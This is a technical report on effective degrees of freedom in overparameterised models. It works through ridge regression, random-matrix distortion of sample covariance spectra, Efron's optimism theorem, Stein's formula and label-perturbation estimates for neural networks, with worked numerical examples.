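# Effective degrees of freedom and the covariance spectrum of features in overparameterised models

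## Features, covariance and eigenvalues: the background

A statistical model is overparameterised when it has more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than training examples. Such a model can usually match every training label exactly, including any wrong ones. A neural network with ten times more parameters than examples can fit its training data perfectly and still predict well on new inputs. This contradicted the traditional expectation that such a model would predict badly because much of what it had fitted was due to chance. The review *Deep learning* (2021) notes that "overfitting" had come to mean both fitting the data too closely and predicting poorly as a result, and that deep learning practice has shown the first can happen without the second.

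The effect doesn't require a neural network. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, fits data with a polynomial of order 150, penalising each coefficient more heavily the higher the power of x it multiplies. When the data have a simple structure, the fitted curve is also simple, because the lightly penalised low-order terms are enough to fit them. When the data are pure noise, the same polynomial passes through every point. It has 151 coefficients in both cases, so the number of coefficients can't explain the difference between the fits. Wilson also compares a 2nd-order polynomial, an unpenalised 15th-order one and a 15th-order one with the growing penalty, on three problems and a range of training-set sizes. The penalised polynomial does at least as well as the others throughout.

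*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) raises a similar doubt about double descent, the pattern in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows. The pattern appears when one tracks complexity by parameter count, which may be a poor measure for non-linear models.

One alternative to counting parameters is to use the model's effective degrees of freedom, which measure how strongly its predictions respond to the training labels. Another is to count the directions in which the model's internal representation of the inputs varies appreciably. Both rely on some regression and linear algebra.

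### Regression, with and without enough data

Suppose there are n training examples, each an input x with a label y equal to an unknown function of x plus random noise of variance σ². The training error is the average squared difference between predictions and labels over these examples. The aim is a low test error, which is the same average over new examples. *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) splits the expected error at a new input into squared bias (how far the average prediction, over many possible training sets, lies from the truth), variance (how much the prediction changes from one training set to another) and σ², which no method can remove.

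A model represents each input x by a vector of p numbers, called the input's features. They can be raw measurements, powers of x as in the polynomial above, random functions of the input, the activations of a network's hidden layer, or the gradient of a network's output with respect to its parameters. A linear model predicts with a weighted sum of features, w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the feature vector and w is the vector of weights. The prediction is linear in the weights but can be nonlinear in x, because the features can be. Linear models are a narrower class than neural networks, but Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024) observe in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* that the vast majority of solvable models of network training are linear in their trainable weights.

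Stack the n feature vectors as the rows of a matrix X, with n rows and p columns, and the labels in a vector y. Least squares picks the weights that minimise the training error, (1/n)‖y − Xw‖². If no feature is a combination of the others, which requires p ≤ n, there is one answer:

w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

With more features than examples the inverse doesn't exist, and infinitely many weight vectors reach the same minimum. Ridge regression, which Hoerl and Kennard named in 1970, restores a unique answer by charging for large weights. It minimises

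(1/n)‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

where λ > 0 is the ridge parameter, and the solution is

w = (XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy/n

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. (Conventions differ. Atanasov and colleagues use this scaling, while Bandeira and colleagues leave out the 1/n, so their λ is n times this one.)

As λ shrinks towards zero, the ridge solution approaches the minimum-norm solution, which is the shortest weight vector that minimises the training error. When the rows of X are linearly independent, that solution fits every label exactly and equals Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

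A small example has one data point with two features, φ = (2, 1), and label 5. Every weight vector w on the line 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fits it perfectly, including (0, 5), with squared length 25, and (2.5, 0), with squared length 6.25. The shortest is (2, 1), with squared length 5, which points in the same direction as the feature vector. Ridge regression gives 5/(5 + λ) times (2, 1), so λ = 5 halves these weights and a λ near zero barely changes them.

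### The covariance matrix and its eigenvalues

The matrix XᵀX/n in the ridge formula is the empirical covariance of the features, usually written Σ̂. It is p × p, and its entry for features j and k is the average of their product over the n training inputs. The population covariance Σ is the same average over all possible inputs. Nobody observes Σ directly, and the difference between the two matrices causes considerable difficulty later in this report.

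A covariance is defined using features with their mean subtracted. Bandeira and colleagues subtract the mean, and Atanasov and colleagues assume it is zero. Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues average the raw products without subtracting the mean when they study the layers of trained image networks in *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022). If the features have mean vector μ, leaving it in adds the matrix μμᵀ to the covariance, and a large μ can produce one dominant eigenvalue that reflects only the average activation, not how inputs differ.

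For a unit vector v in feature space, vᵀΣ̂v is the average squared distance of the training inputs along v. If the features have mean zero, this is the variance along v. An eigenvector of Σ̂ satisfies Σ̂v = sv, so the variance along it is the eigenvalue s. The first eigenvector is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all those before it. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance, so the share that each direction explains is its eigenvalue divided by this sum.

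This is principal component analysis, which goes back to Karl Pearson in 1901. Johnstone's *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices* illustrates it with a study by Menozzi, Piazza and Cavalli-Sforza of gene frequencies at 400 places in Europe. With 38 genes there were 38 possible directions, but the first three explained 27%, 18% and 11% of the variance. A map of the first direction shows a trend from Asia Minor to Britain and Scandinavia, and closely resembles the archaeologists' map of the spread of farming.

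The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues, from largest to smallest. This report uses "empirical spectral covariance", a phrase with no single standard meaning, for the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the sample covariance of features. This differs from the spectrum of a network's weight matrices, which other researchers have also used to predict generalisation.

A spectrum of five eigenvalues will serve as a running example:

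| Eigenvalue | Typical spread (square root) | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 75.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 18.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.3% |

A linear model on these features has five parameters, but two directions hold almost 94% of the variance. Five therefore seems too many, but counting only those two would ignore directions that might matter for the labels. Most measures in this subject give a number in between.

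Small eigenvalues matter for regression because noise affects the least-squares weights most along their eigenvectors. The data vary little in those directions, so they constrain the weights only weakly. The weight along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s has variance σ²/(ns), where σ² is the noise variance and n is the number of samples. With σ² = 1 and n = 100, the variance is 0.000625 along the first direction of the example and 0.16 along the last, 256 times as much.

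Ridge regression multiplies each of these least-squares weights by s/(s + λ). At λ = 1 the factor is 16/17 for the first direction and 1/17 for the last. The variance of the last weight falls from 0.16 to about 0.0006. This shrinkage also introduces bias, because if the true function depends on the last direction, ridge regression keeps only 6% of that dependence.

### The kernel matrix

The same features also give a second matrix, the kernel matrix or Gram matrix, K = XXᵀ. It has one row and one column for each of the n training examples. Its entry for examples i and j is the inner product φ(x_i)·φ(x_j), which measures how similar the two feature vectors are. Kernel methods work with K directly, so they can use feature vectors of infinite length.

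K/n and Σ̂ have the same nonzero eigenvalues. To see this, suppose XᵀXv = av with a not zero. Multiplying both sides by X gives XXᵀ(Xv) = a(Xv). Xv isn't the zero vector, because XᵀXv isn't, so Xv is an eigenvector of XXᵀ with the same eigenvalue a. The same argument works in the other direction, and dividing by n gives the claim. In the small example above, XXᵀ is the single number 5, and XᵀX is a 2-by-2 matrix with eigenvalues 5 and 0. If the five-eigenvalue spectrum came from 100 examples, K would be a 100-by-100 matrix with nonzero eigenvalues 1600, 400, 100, 25 and 6.25, and its other 95 eigenvalues would be zero.

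So Σ̂ has at most n nonzero eigenvalues, however many features there are. This makes the opening puzzle somewhat less strange. In a linear model with p = 10n, the training inputs don't vary along at least nine tenths of the directions in feature space. The training labels give no information about the weights along those directions, and both ridge regression and the minimum-norm solution set them to zero.

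The remaining n directions are enough to fit n noisy labels exactly, so the puzzle is still unsolved. Counting n parameters instead of p would give every such model the same complexity, whatever its features. Telling a good model from a bad one requires the sizes of the nonzero eigenvalues as well as their number.

### Why sample eigenvalues mislead

Eigenvalues computed from a sample are systematically distorted. If the number of features stays fixed while the number of inputs n grows, the sample covariance Σ̂ converges to the true covariance Σ and the distortion disappears. It often persists in deep learning, where a hidden layer may have several thousand units and the number of available inputs may be of the same order.

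Johnstone gives an extreme example with ten independent features, each with variance 1, so Σ is the identity and all ten population eigenvalues equal 1. With only ten examples, the eigenvalues of a typical sample covariance range from 0.003 to 3.07, a thousandfold spread. The largest is too large because it is the variance along whichever direction this particular sample happens to vary most, and with many directions to choose from, the variance along one of them will be well above 1. The smallest is too small because it is the variance along the direction in which the sample varies least.

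Marchenko and Pastur worked out the general pattern in 1967. Let p and n grow together with the ratio γ = p/n fixed, and let Σ be the identity. For γ ≤ 1 the histogram of sample eigenvalues t settles down to the density

√((b₊ − t)(t − b₋)) / (2πγt), between b₋ = (1 − √γ)² and b₊ = (1 + √γ)²

When the ratio of features to samples, γ, is 1/4, the eigenvalues spread from (1 − √γ)² = 0.25 to (1 + √γ)² = 2.25. Their average stays at 1, and their variance is γ. When there are more features than samples, a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues is exactly zero, and the rest lie between (1 − √γ)² and (1 + √γ)².

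| Features per sample (γ) | Population eigenvalues | Sample eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | all 1 | 0.25 to 2.25 |
| 1/2 | all 1 | 0.09 to 2.91 |
| 1 | all 1 | 0 to 4 |
| 10 | all 1 | 90% are zero, the rest 4.7 to 17.3 |

The last row is the model from the opening puzzle, whose features have variance 1 in every direction in the population. In the sample, nine in ten directions have zero variance, and the rest have variances between about 5 and 17.

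*Spectrum estimation for large dimensional covariance matrices using random matrix theory* warns that sample eigenvalues plotted in order can show a smooth decline, which may mislead readers into concluding that some directions matter more than others. The paper proposes a method that uses Marchenko–Pastur theory to estimate the population spectrum from the sample spectrum. For identity covariance, the method put nearly all the eigenvalues close to 1, and over 1,000 simulations it clearly outperformed the raw sample eigenvalues.

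Sampling can also hide real structure. Suppose one direction has population variance ℓ, larger than 1, and all the others have variance 1. Johnstone reports that this direction produces a sample eigenvalue outside the Marchenko–Pastur range only if ℓ exceeds 1 + √γ. The eigenvalue is then near ℓ(1 + γ/(ℓ − 1)), which overestimates ℓ. Bandeira and colleagues simulate both cases with 500 features and 1,000 samples, where the threshold is about 1.71. A direction with variance 2.5 produces an eigenvalue clearly separate from the rest, which the formula places at about 3.33, while a direction with variance 1.5 produces no visible outlier.

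Johnstone describes a simulation by the economist Brown, built to resemble New York Stock Exchange data, in which four common factors drove the returns of 50 to 200 securities over 80 periods. The sample spectrum showed only one factor, at an inflated size, and the other three could not be distinguished from the noise eigenvalues. The reason was not fully understood until Harding applied the threshold formula.

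Sampling distorts the spectrum even when the true covariance isn't the identity, as is the case for real features. For Gaussian features, Atanasov and colleagues write the sample covariance as Σ̂ = √Σ W √Σ, where W is the sample covariance of structureless noise with the same dimensions. Sampling therefore multiplies the true covariance by a matrix with a Marchenko–Pastur spectrum, and many kinds of non-Gaussian data behave the same way when p and n are large. The size of the distortion depends on γ. For five features and 1,000 samples, the eigenvalues of W lie roughly between 0.86 and 1.15, so the spectrum 16, 4, 1, 0.25, 0.0625 would be almost unchanged. For a hidden layer of 4,096 units measured on 50,000 inputs, they run from about 0.51 to 1.65, so even if the true eigenvalues were all equal, the largest sample eigenvalue would be about three times the smallest.

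## Degrees of freedom of a fitted model, from 1973

For least squares with p features and more than p examples, the number of parameters is a good measure of how closely the model follows its labels. The predictions at the training inputs, or fitted values, are

ŷ = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = Hy

The hat matrix is H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ. Its entry in row i and column j is the amount by which fitted value i rises when label j rises by one, so each diagonal entry measures a label's effect on its own fitted value. The diagonal entries add up to the trace of H, which is p, because moving the last factor of the product to the front leaves the trace unchanged and gives XᵀX(XᵀX)⁻¹, the p × p identity. In the simplest case, the model predicts the average label everywhere. Raising one label by one then raises its own fitted value by 1/n, so the n diagonal entries add up to 1.

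In 1973, Mallows used the number of fitted parameters, p, to compare regressions of different sizes. *Effective Degrees of Freedom* (Janson, Fithian and Hastie, 2013) recounts that the sum of squared training errors understates the expected squared error on new labels by 2σ²p on average, where σ² is the noise variance. Mallows proposed adding this amount back and choosing the model with the smallest total.

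*Degrees of Freedom* (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "degrees of freedom" in statistics. In a t-test or a chi-squared test, the phrase refers to the distribution of the test statistic. In model selection, the sense used here, it means the effective number of parameters.

The trace of H measures degrees of freedom for any method of the form ŷ = Hy, provided H doesn't depend on the labels. Statisticians call such methods linear smoothers. For example, a moving average that replaces each label with the mean of itself and its two neighbours has 1/3 in each diagonal entry of H (ignoring the two ends), so it has about n/3 degrees of freedom, although it has no parameters in the usual sense. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, credit this line of work to Mallows, to Craven and Wahba in 1978 and to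 Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani in 1987. Generalised cross-validation, which estimates test error from the training data alone, also uses the trace.

### The ridge formula

Ridge regression is a linear smoother with hat matrix

H = X(XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ/n

Moving the last factor to the front again gives the trace of Σ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹, where Σ̂ is the empirical covariance. Both factors have the same eigenvectors, so along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s the product is just s/(s + λ). The degrees of freedom are therefore

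df = sum of s/(s + λ) over the eigenvalues s of Σ̂

These are the same factors by which ridge regression shrinks the least-squares weights. For the five-eigenvalue spectrum of the previous section they are:

| Eigenvalue | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.941 | 0.615 |
| 4 | 0.976 | 0.800 | 0.286 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0.091 |
| 0.25 | 0.714 | 0.200 | 0.024 |
| 0.0625 | 0.385 | 0.059 | 0.006 |
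| **Degrees of freedom** | **3.98** | **2.50** | **1.02** |

At λ = 1 the total is exactly 2.5, because 16/17 + 1/17 = 1, 4/5 + 1/5 = 1, and the middle eigenvalue adds 1/2. A direction counts as nearly one parameter when its eigenvalue is far above λ and as almost none when it is far below. Kaufman and Rosset (2013), in *When Does More Regularization Imply Fewer Degrees of Freedom?*, give the same formula for an objective without the 1/n.

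A thousand features that never vary would add a thousand parameters but no degrees of freedom. The sum cannot exceed n, however large p is, because Σ̂ has at most n nonzero eigenvalues. As λ shrinks to zero, the sum rises to the number of nonzero eigenvalues, which is n for any model that fits all its labels exactly, whether or not it predicts new data well.

### Covariance and optimism

The trace formula fails when H depends on the labels. Boosting builds a model from many small fits, and its common form uses the labels to choose a feature at each step. One can still compute the trace of the matrix that mapped the observed labels to the fitted values. Hastie (2008), in *Comment*, compared that trace with the exact degrees of freedom on prostate cancer data and on a simulated smoothing problem. The trace was much too low in both, because the formula assumes the features were fixed in advance.

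Efron's definition, from the 1980s, covers such methods. Keep the training inputs fixed and imagine drawing the noise in the labels again and again, refitting each time. The classical degrees of freedom are

df = (1/σ²) × the sum over i of Cov(y_i, ŷ_i)

When a model fits noise, each fitted value rises and falls with its own label, so the covariances Cov(y_i, ŷ_i) are large. For a linear smoother, Cov(y_i, ŷ_i) is σ² times the ith diagonal entry of H, so the definition reduces to the trace of H.

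The reason for using a covariance, and not some other measure of dependence, is Efron's optimism theorem. Write each label as y_i = μ_i + ε_i, with μ_i the true value and ε_i noise of variance σ². Let y_i* be a new label at the same input, with fresh noise. The fresh noise is independent of the fit, so

E(y_i* − ŷ_i)² = σ² + E(μ_i − ŷ_i)²

For the training label the noise isn't independent of the fit, and expanding the square leaves a cross term:

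E(y_i − ŷ_i)² = σ² + E(μ_i − ŷ_i)² − 2Cov(y_i, ŷ_i)

Subtract the second line from the first and average over the n examples:

expected error on new labels − expected training error = 2σ²·df/n

The left-hand side is the optimism of the training error. The proof assumes nothing about the fitting method and, about the noise, only that its variance is finite.

With n = 100, σ² = 1 and a correct model, least squares on five features has an expected training error of 0.95 and an expected error on new labels of 1.05. The gap is 2 × 5/100 = 0.10. Ridge regression with the spectrum above and λ = 1 has a gap of 0.05. Patil and colleagues define a method as having d degrees of freedom if its gap equals that of least squares on d features. By this definition, the ridge fit has 2.5 degrees of freedom, because its gap is half that of least squares on five features.

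Degrees of freedom describe a fitting procedure applied to particular data, unlike the complexity measures of learning theory. Patil and colleagues give the example of a linear model trained once by least squares and once with a strong ridge penalty. The model's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a whole class of functions can fit random labels, is the same in both cases, but its degrees of freedom differ.

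The theorem applies only to new labels drawn at the training inputs. This restriction makes little difference for smooth functions of a few features with plenty of data, but it can make a large difference with many features, because a model can be accurate at the training inputs and erratic between them.

### Derivatives and perturbed labels

Efron's covariance refers to many draws of the noise, and in practice there is only one. Stein's formula, from 1981, gets around this when the noise is Gaussian and the fitted values change continuously with the labels (there is also a mild condition on their derivatives):

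df = the expected value of the sum over i of ∂ŷ_i/∂y_i

The standard normal density φ satisfies φ′(z) = −zφ(z), so integration by parts gives E[Z f(Z)] = E[f′(Z)] for a standard normal Z. Applying this to each label in turn, with the others held fixed, converts every covariance into a derivative. The derivatives can be calculated from a single data set, and adding 2σ²/n times their sum to the training error gives an unbiased estimate of the error on new labels, known as Stein's unbiased risk estimate. Tibshirani and Rosset, in *Excess Optimism*, describe the common practice of choosing a tuning parameter to minimise this estimate, and ask how much bias that choice introduces.

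Ye's generalised degrees of freedom, from 1998, add up the rate at which each average fitted value changes with the true mean of its own label. For Gaussian noise this agrees with Efron's covariance even if the fitted values jump as the labels change, because averaging over the noise smooths out the jumps. The usual estimation procedure treats the fitting method as a black box, so it needs no explicit derivative. It adds a little random noise to every label, refits the model, and repeats this many times. It then regresses each example's fitted value on its perturbed label and adds up the slopes.

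Hauenstein, Dormann and Wood (2016), in *Computing AIC for black-box models using Generalised Degrees of Freedom*, tried the recipe on 250 simulated data points. It gave 15.1 degrees of freedom for a regression with 15 coefficients, as it should, 38.5 for boosted trees and 58.7 for a small neural network. For a random forest, which averages many randomised decision trees, it gave −0.04. A forest does respond to its labels, but they explain that its predictions varied more from one random refit to the next than in response to the perturbations. The recipe also needed much more computation than cross-validation. A hundred repetitions took 25,000 model fits, against 1,000 for a hundred repetitions of tenfold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the data and tests on the rest, ten times over.

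### Deep networks in 2016

Gao and Jojic (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the extra computation to one training run. They worked on classification, where each label is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for the others, and the network outputs a probability for each class. They added Gaussian noise, scaled by 0.00001, to the label vectors and retrained the network with the same random seed and data order. Then they multiplied the change in each probability by the unscaled noise for the matching label entry, summed the products, and divided by the scale. The noise is independent across entries, so the effects of one entry's noise on other entries' predictions cancel on average, leaving the sum of Stein's derivatives. Reusing the seed avoids the problem that arose with random forests.

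Their first network learned XOR, the function that is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. The network had nine parameters and four degrees of freedom. They attributed this to symmetries among the weights, but a simpler explanation might be that XOR has only four possible inputs, so a lookup table with one free probability for each would also have four degrees of freedom.

The larger experiments used networks of one to four hidden layers on synthetic data and two image data sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). On the synthetic data, the networks had roughly one degree of freedom per hundred parameters. Wider networks had more degrees of freedom, and deeper networks had fewer than shallower ones with the same number of parameters. Weight decay, the neural-network name for a ridge penalty, strongly reduced the degrees of freedom on all three data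 sets. Dropout (randomly switching off units in training) had little effect on the synthetic data and more on the images.

Gao and Jojic also used the degrees of freedom to choose between networks, by adding twice their number to the training error. The resulting rankings agreed almost perfectly with those from fivefold cross-validation, with rank correlations between 0.985 and 0.994. When the raw parameter count replaced the degrees of freedom, the correlations were between −0.67 and −0.95. This is strong evidence against counting parameters but weaker evidence for the degrees of freedom, because the comparison doesn't include uncorrected training error, which might have ranked these networks nearly as well. The networks are also dated, with sigmoid units, at most 700 units per layer, and each layer pre-trained to reconstruct corrupted inputs.

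### Small networks with binary outcomes

Later work has concentrated on much smaller networks. In some simulations in *A Statistical-Modelling Approach to Feedforward Neural Network Model Selection* (2022), the degrees of freedom again fell below the number of parameters, which the paper takes as a sign of redundancy in the fitted model. Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, found that the degrees of freedom can also be well above the number of parameters.

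They studied networks with a single hidden layer that predict a yes-or-no outcome. Gao and Jojic had treated such labels as numbers and nudged them slightly. Zhou and Landsittel kept them binary, so the only possible perturbation was to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Flipping every label at once would destroy the signal, so they flipped a few at a time:

1. Pick k of the n labels at random, flip them, refit the network and record all n fitted probabilities.
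2. Restore those labels, pick k that haven't yet had their turn, and continue until every label has been flipped once. One pass takes n/k refits, rounded up.
3. Repeat the whole pass N times.
4. For each example, regress its fitted probability on its label across all the refits. The sum of the n slopes is the estimate.

Because the label takes only two values, each slope is the average fitted probability when the label is 1 minus the average when it is 0. No slope can exceed 1, so the estimate can't exceed n.

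In the main simulations n was 200, k was 20 and N was 100, which makes 1,000 refits for one estimate. The labels were 1 with probability 0.3, regardless of the inputs, so there was nothing to learn. The networks had 2, 4 or 8 inputs and 2, 5 or 10 hidden units, with weight decay of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. (This penalty is added to a loss summed over the examples, so it corresponds to a ridge parameter n times smaller in the scaling used above.)

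For comparison, Zhou and Landsittel derived a count from cross-validation. Akaike's information criterion, a standard score for comparing models, is −2 times the log-likelihood on the training data plus twice the number of parameters. In large samples it approximates −2 times the log-likelihood on held-out data. Setting the two equal and solving for the number of parameters gives the training log-likelihood minus the held-out one, and they estimated this difference with ten folds. Some of their results for continuous inputs follow, with parameter counts from their formula, (inputs + 2) × hidden units + 1.

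| Inputs | Hidden units | Parameters | Label flipping, decay 0.01 | Cross-validation, decay 0.01 | Label flipping, decay 0.1 | Cross-validation, decay 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 10.2 | 11.3 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 41 | 39.1 | 57.4 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 31 | 49.7 | 79.6 | 28.2 | 32.1 |
| 8 | 2 | 21 | 36.1 | 56.0 | 26.8 | 31.5 |
| 8 | 10 | 101 | 178.4 | 403.6 | 116.4 | 149.1 |

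The two counts are close for small or heavily penalised networks. For the largest network with the weakest penalty, the cross-validation count is more than twice the other count and more than twice the number of examples. Its standard error is also much larger, at 57 compared with about 1.

The gap usually narrowed when the labels came from a network of the type being fitted, so that there was a pattern to learn. It also narrowed when the task was to predict low birth weight from data on 189 births. With ten hidden units and decay of 0.01, a network using the two predictors that cross-validation had selected (the mother's weight and any history of premature labour) had 9.3 degrees of freedom by label flipping and 8.8 by cross-validation. With all eight predictors, the estimates were 125 and 270.

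Zhou and Landsittel conclude that label flipping is the more robust measure because it doesn't assume a correct likelihood. It is certainly more stable, but as a correction to the training error it falls well short in the eight-predictor case. Their figures imply that the network's training loss (the negative log-likelihood) was about 23. Adding 125 gives 148, while the held-out loss was 293. A model with no predictors scored 117, so the corrected figure would still have been enough to reject the network, but it understates how bad the network was. Part of the shortfall must come from the loss function, since a confident wrong prediction can lower the log-likelihood by any amount but can't add more than 1 to the flipping count. The held-out examples also have new inputs, which Efron's theorem doesn't cover.

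Studies disagree about whether the number of labels flipped at once matters. Hauenstein and colleagues had also tried flipping labels in binary data, and found that the estimate depended on how many they flipped, varying by a factor of two for neural networks. They recommended cross-validation. Zhou and Landsittel's estimates barely changed as k went from 1 to 20, but they tested this only on networks with three inputs and five hidden units, and never flipped more than a tenth of the labels, whereas Hauenstein and colleagues flipped up to about half. Flipping few labels seems safer, but it requires more refits.

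### More degrees of freedom than parameters

A network with 101 parameters and 178 degrees of freedom is puzzling if degrees of freedom are supposed to be a corrected parameter count. Janson and colleagues had already argued that they aren't, in a paper subtitled "A Flawed Metaphor".

Their simplest example has two labels, each with true mean A and noise of variance 1, and two features, one for each label. The method fits whichever single feature reduces the training error more, so in effect it keeps the larger label as its own fitted value and predicts 0 for the other. With A = 10,000, their simulation gave about 5,630 degrees of freedom, whereas one would guess between one and two, since the method estimates one coefficient after choosing between two features.

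When A is large, the first fitted value is about A if ε₁ is larger than ε₂ and 0 otherwise, so a tiny change in the noise can move it by 10,000. Adding the covariances for both labels gives roughly A times the expected value of the larger of ε₁ and ε₂, which is 0.564A. The degrees of freedom therefore grow without limit as A does, although the model stays the same. Janson and colleagues prove that something similar can happen with least squares over any closed set of candidate fits that isn't convex (a convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points). They also show the effect in a more ordinary regression with 50 observations and 15 features, where choosing the best subset of some smaller sizes uses more degrees of freedom than the full model's 15. They tried a few random data sets before finding one that showed the effect strongly.

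This is consistent with the optimism theorem. Janson and colleagues accept that degrees of freedom measure optimism by definition, but they object to reading the number as a model's size. In the example with 5,630 degrees of freedom, the method predicts 0 for a label near 10,000, so its total squared error is around 100 million on both training labels and new ones. The gap between training error and error on new labels is twice the degrees of freedom, or about 11,300, which is only roughly 0.01% of the error. The count is enormous because it is measured in units of the noise variance, and the noise here is tiny compared with the model's errors.

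Ryan Tibshirani (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, traces the excess to jumps in the fitted values. He extends Stein's formula to cover them by adding a term for each jump, equal to its height times the probability density of the label at that point. In the two-label example, the ordinary derivatives contribute 1, for the one coefficient, and the jumps contribute the other 0.564A. He calls the jumps' contribution the search degrees of freedom, which comes from using the labels to choose the features.

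Searching for the best subset of features adds more degrees of freedom when many subsets fit about equally well. Tibshirani considers 100 uncorrelated features, with a penalty on the number selected. If none of them is related to the labels, the search adds up to about 48 degrees of freedom to those of the coefficients, with the peak when the method selects 32 features on average. If ten features have strong and equal effects, selecting ten adds almost no extra degrees of freedom, because the method selects the same ten every time. Selecting five adds more than 30, because many sets of five are about equally good. The lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, also selects features, but its degrees of freedom equal the average number it selects, because it shrinks the coefficients it keeps and this exactly offsets the effect of the search.

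So the objection has little force for ridge regression on fixed features, where the sum of s/(s + λ) always falls as λ rises and never exceeds n or p. Ridge regression can also limit the squared length of the weights directly instead of penalising it, and Kaufman and Rosset found cases in which a tighter limit increases the degrees of freedom. But they also prove, under the conditions of Stein's formula, that a linear model fitted under any convex limit has no more degrees of freedom than plain least squares on the same features.

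Neural networks have no such guarantee. The fits that a network of a given size can produce don't generally form a convex set, and training its hidden units amounts to searching for features. That is probably why a network with 21 parameters can have 36 degrees of freedom when its labels are pure noise.

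## Effective parameters from the curvature of the loss, from 1991

One way to estimate the effective number of parameters is to measure how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their fitted values. This needs only one trained model, so it takes less computation than perturbing the labels and refitting the network hundreds of times. A steep rise means that the data determine the weights closely, while a flat loss means that many other values would have fitted just as well.

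The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Moving a small distance t from a minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h raises the loss by about ht²/2. Here the loss is the negative log-likelihood summed over the training examples, which for Gaussian noise of variance σ² is the total squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. For a linear model, the Hessian is XᵀX/σ², or n/σ² times the empirical covariance Σ̂. With σ² = 1 and n = 100, the curvatures in the running example range from 6.25 to 1600.

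For a neural network with squared error, the Hessian is the sum of two terms. The first is n/σ² times the uncentred covariance of the gradient features. The second multiplies second derivatives of the network's output by the errors on the training labels, so it is zero when the network fits every label exactly. Couto, Mourão and colleagues (2025), in *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point*, note that the first term has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the tangent kernel, the kernel matrix of the gradient features.

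The simplest count is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. For a two-layer network without activation functions, Couto and colleagues find one nonzero eigenvalue per input, however wide the hidden layer is. A network with 10 inputs and 50 hidden units therefore has 10 effective parameters out of 550, which makes sense because it can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. But when they use the error function (an S-shaped curve) as the activation, every eigenvalue is nonzero, so the count equals the number of weights. Many of those eigenvalues are close to zero, so a useful count needs some standard for how large a curvature must be to count.

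### Comparing the data with a prior

Two neighbouring papers in the proceedings of a 1991 conference addressed this. MacKay, in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, compared the curvature with a prior, the distribution that a Bayesian gives the weights before seeing any data. Suppose the prior is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/z in every direction, so that z is its strength. Once the data arrive, the variance along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue h falls from 1/z to 1/(h + z). The data have removed a fraction h/(h + z) of it, and these fractions add up to

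effective number of parameters = sum of h/(h + z) over the eigenvalues h of the Hessian

For a linear model this is the ridge formula. The most probable weights minimise ‖y − Xw‖²/(2σ²) + z‖w‖²/2, and multiplying by 2σ²/n gives the ridge objective with λ = σ²z/n. Since h = ns/σ², h/(h + z) equals s/(s + λ). In the running example, λ = 1 corresponds to z = 100, a prior standard deviation of 0.1 for each weight. The posterior standard deviation falls to 0.024 along the first direction but only to 0.097 along the last, and the effective number of parameters is again 2.5.

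As MacKay explains in *Bayesian Interpolation*, each well-determined parameter inevitably fits about one unit of noise. The squared training errors, divided by σ², should therefore add up to n minus the effective number of parameters, rather than n or n minus the full count. The effective number can also be used to choose z from the training data alone, because at the most probable z, z times the squared length of the weights equals the effective number. MacKay tried this on a curve made of 60 basis functions. The method gave a range for z of 1.3 to 5.0, and the values that minimised the error on two test sets were further apart than the ends of that range.

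The other paper came from Moody, in *The Effective Number of Parameters*, and didn't use a prior. Moody expanded the training and test errors of a nonlinear model in powers of the noise and obtained, to second order,

expected test error ≈ expected training error + 2σ²·p_eff/n

This is Efron's optimism formula with p_eff as the degrees of freedom. The calculation of p_eff starts with how much a small change in one label changes the loss gradient with respect to each weight. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian of the penalised loss gives the size of the resulting shift in the weights, and multiplying that shift by the gradient of the network's output gives the change in that label's own fitted value. For squared error, adding these changes over all labels gives the sum of derivatives in Stein's formula without refitting. For a linear model, this sum is the trace of the hat matrix.

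Moody tested the formula on sets of 50 points generated by a sum of three sigmoids (S-shaped functions) plus noise, fitting a model of the same form with weight decay. The value of p_eff agreed, within experimental error, with the count implied by the actual gap between training and test error. A simplified version that treated the model as linear in its weights agreed only under very heavy weight decay.

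MacKay describes the two counts as identical, which is true for linear models, but Moody's experiment shows that even a tiny network can be far from linear. MacKay also found that Moody's error estimate didn't always predict test error well. He explained that its derivation, like Efron's theorem, assumes that the test inputs are the same as the training inputs.

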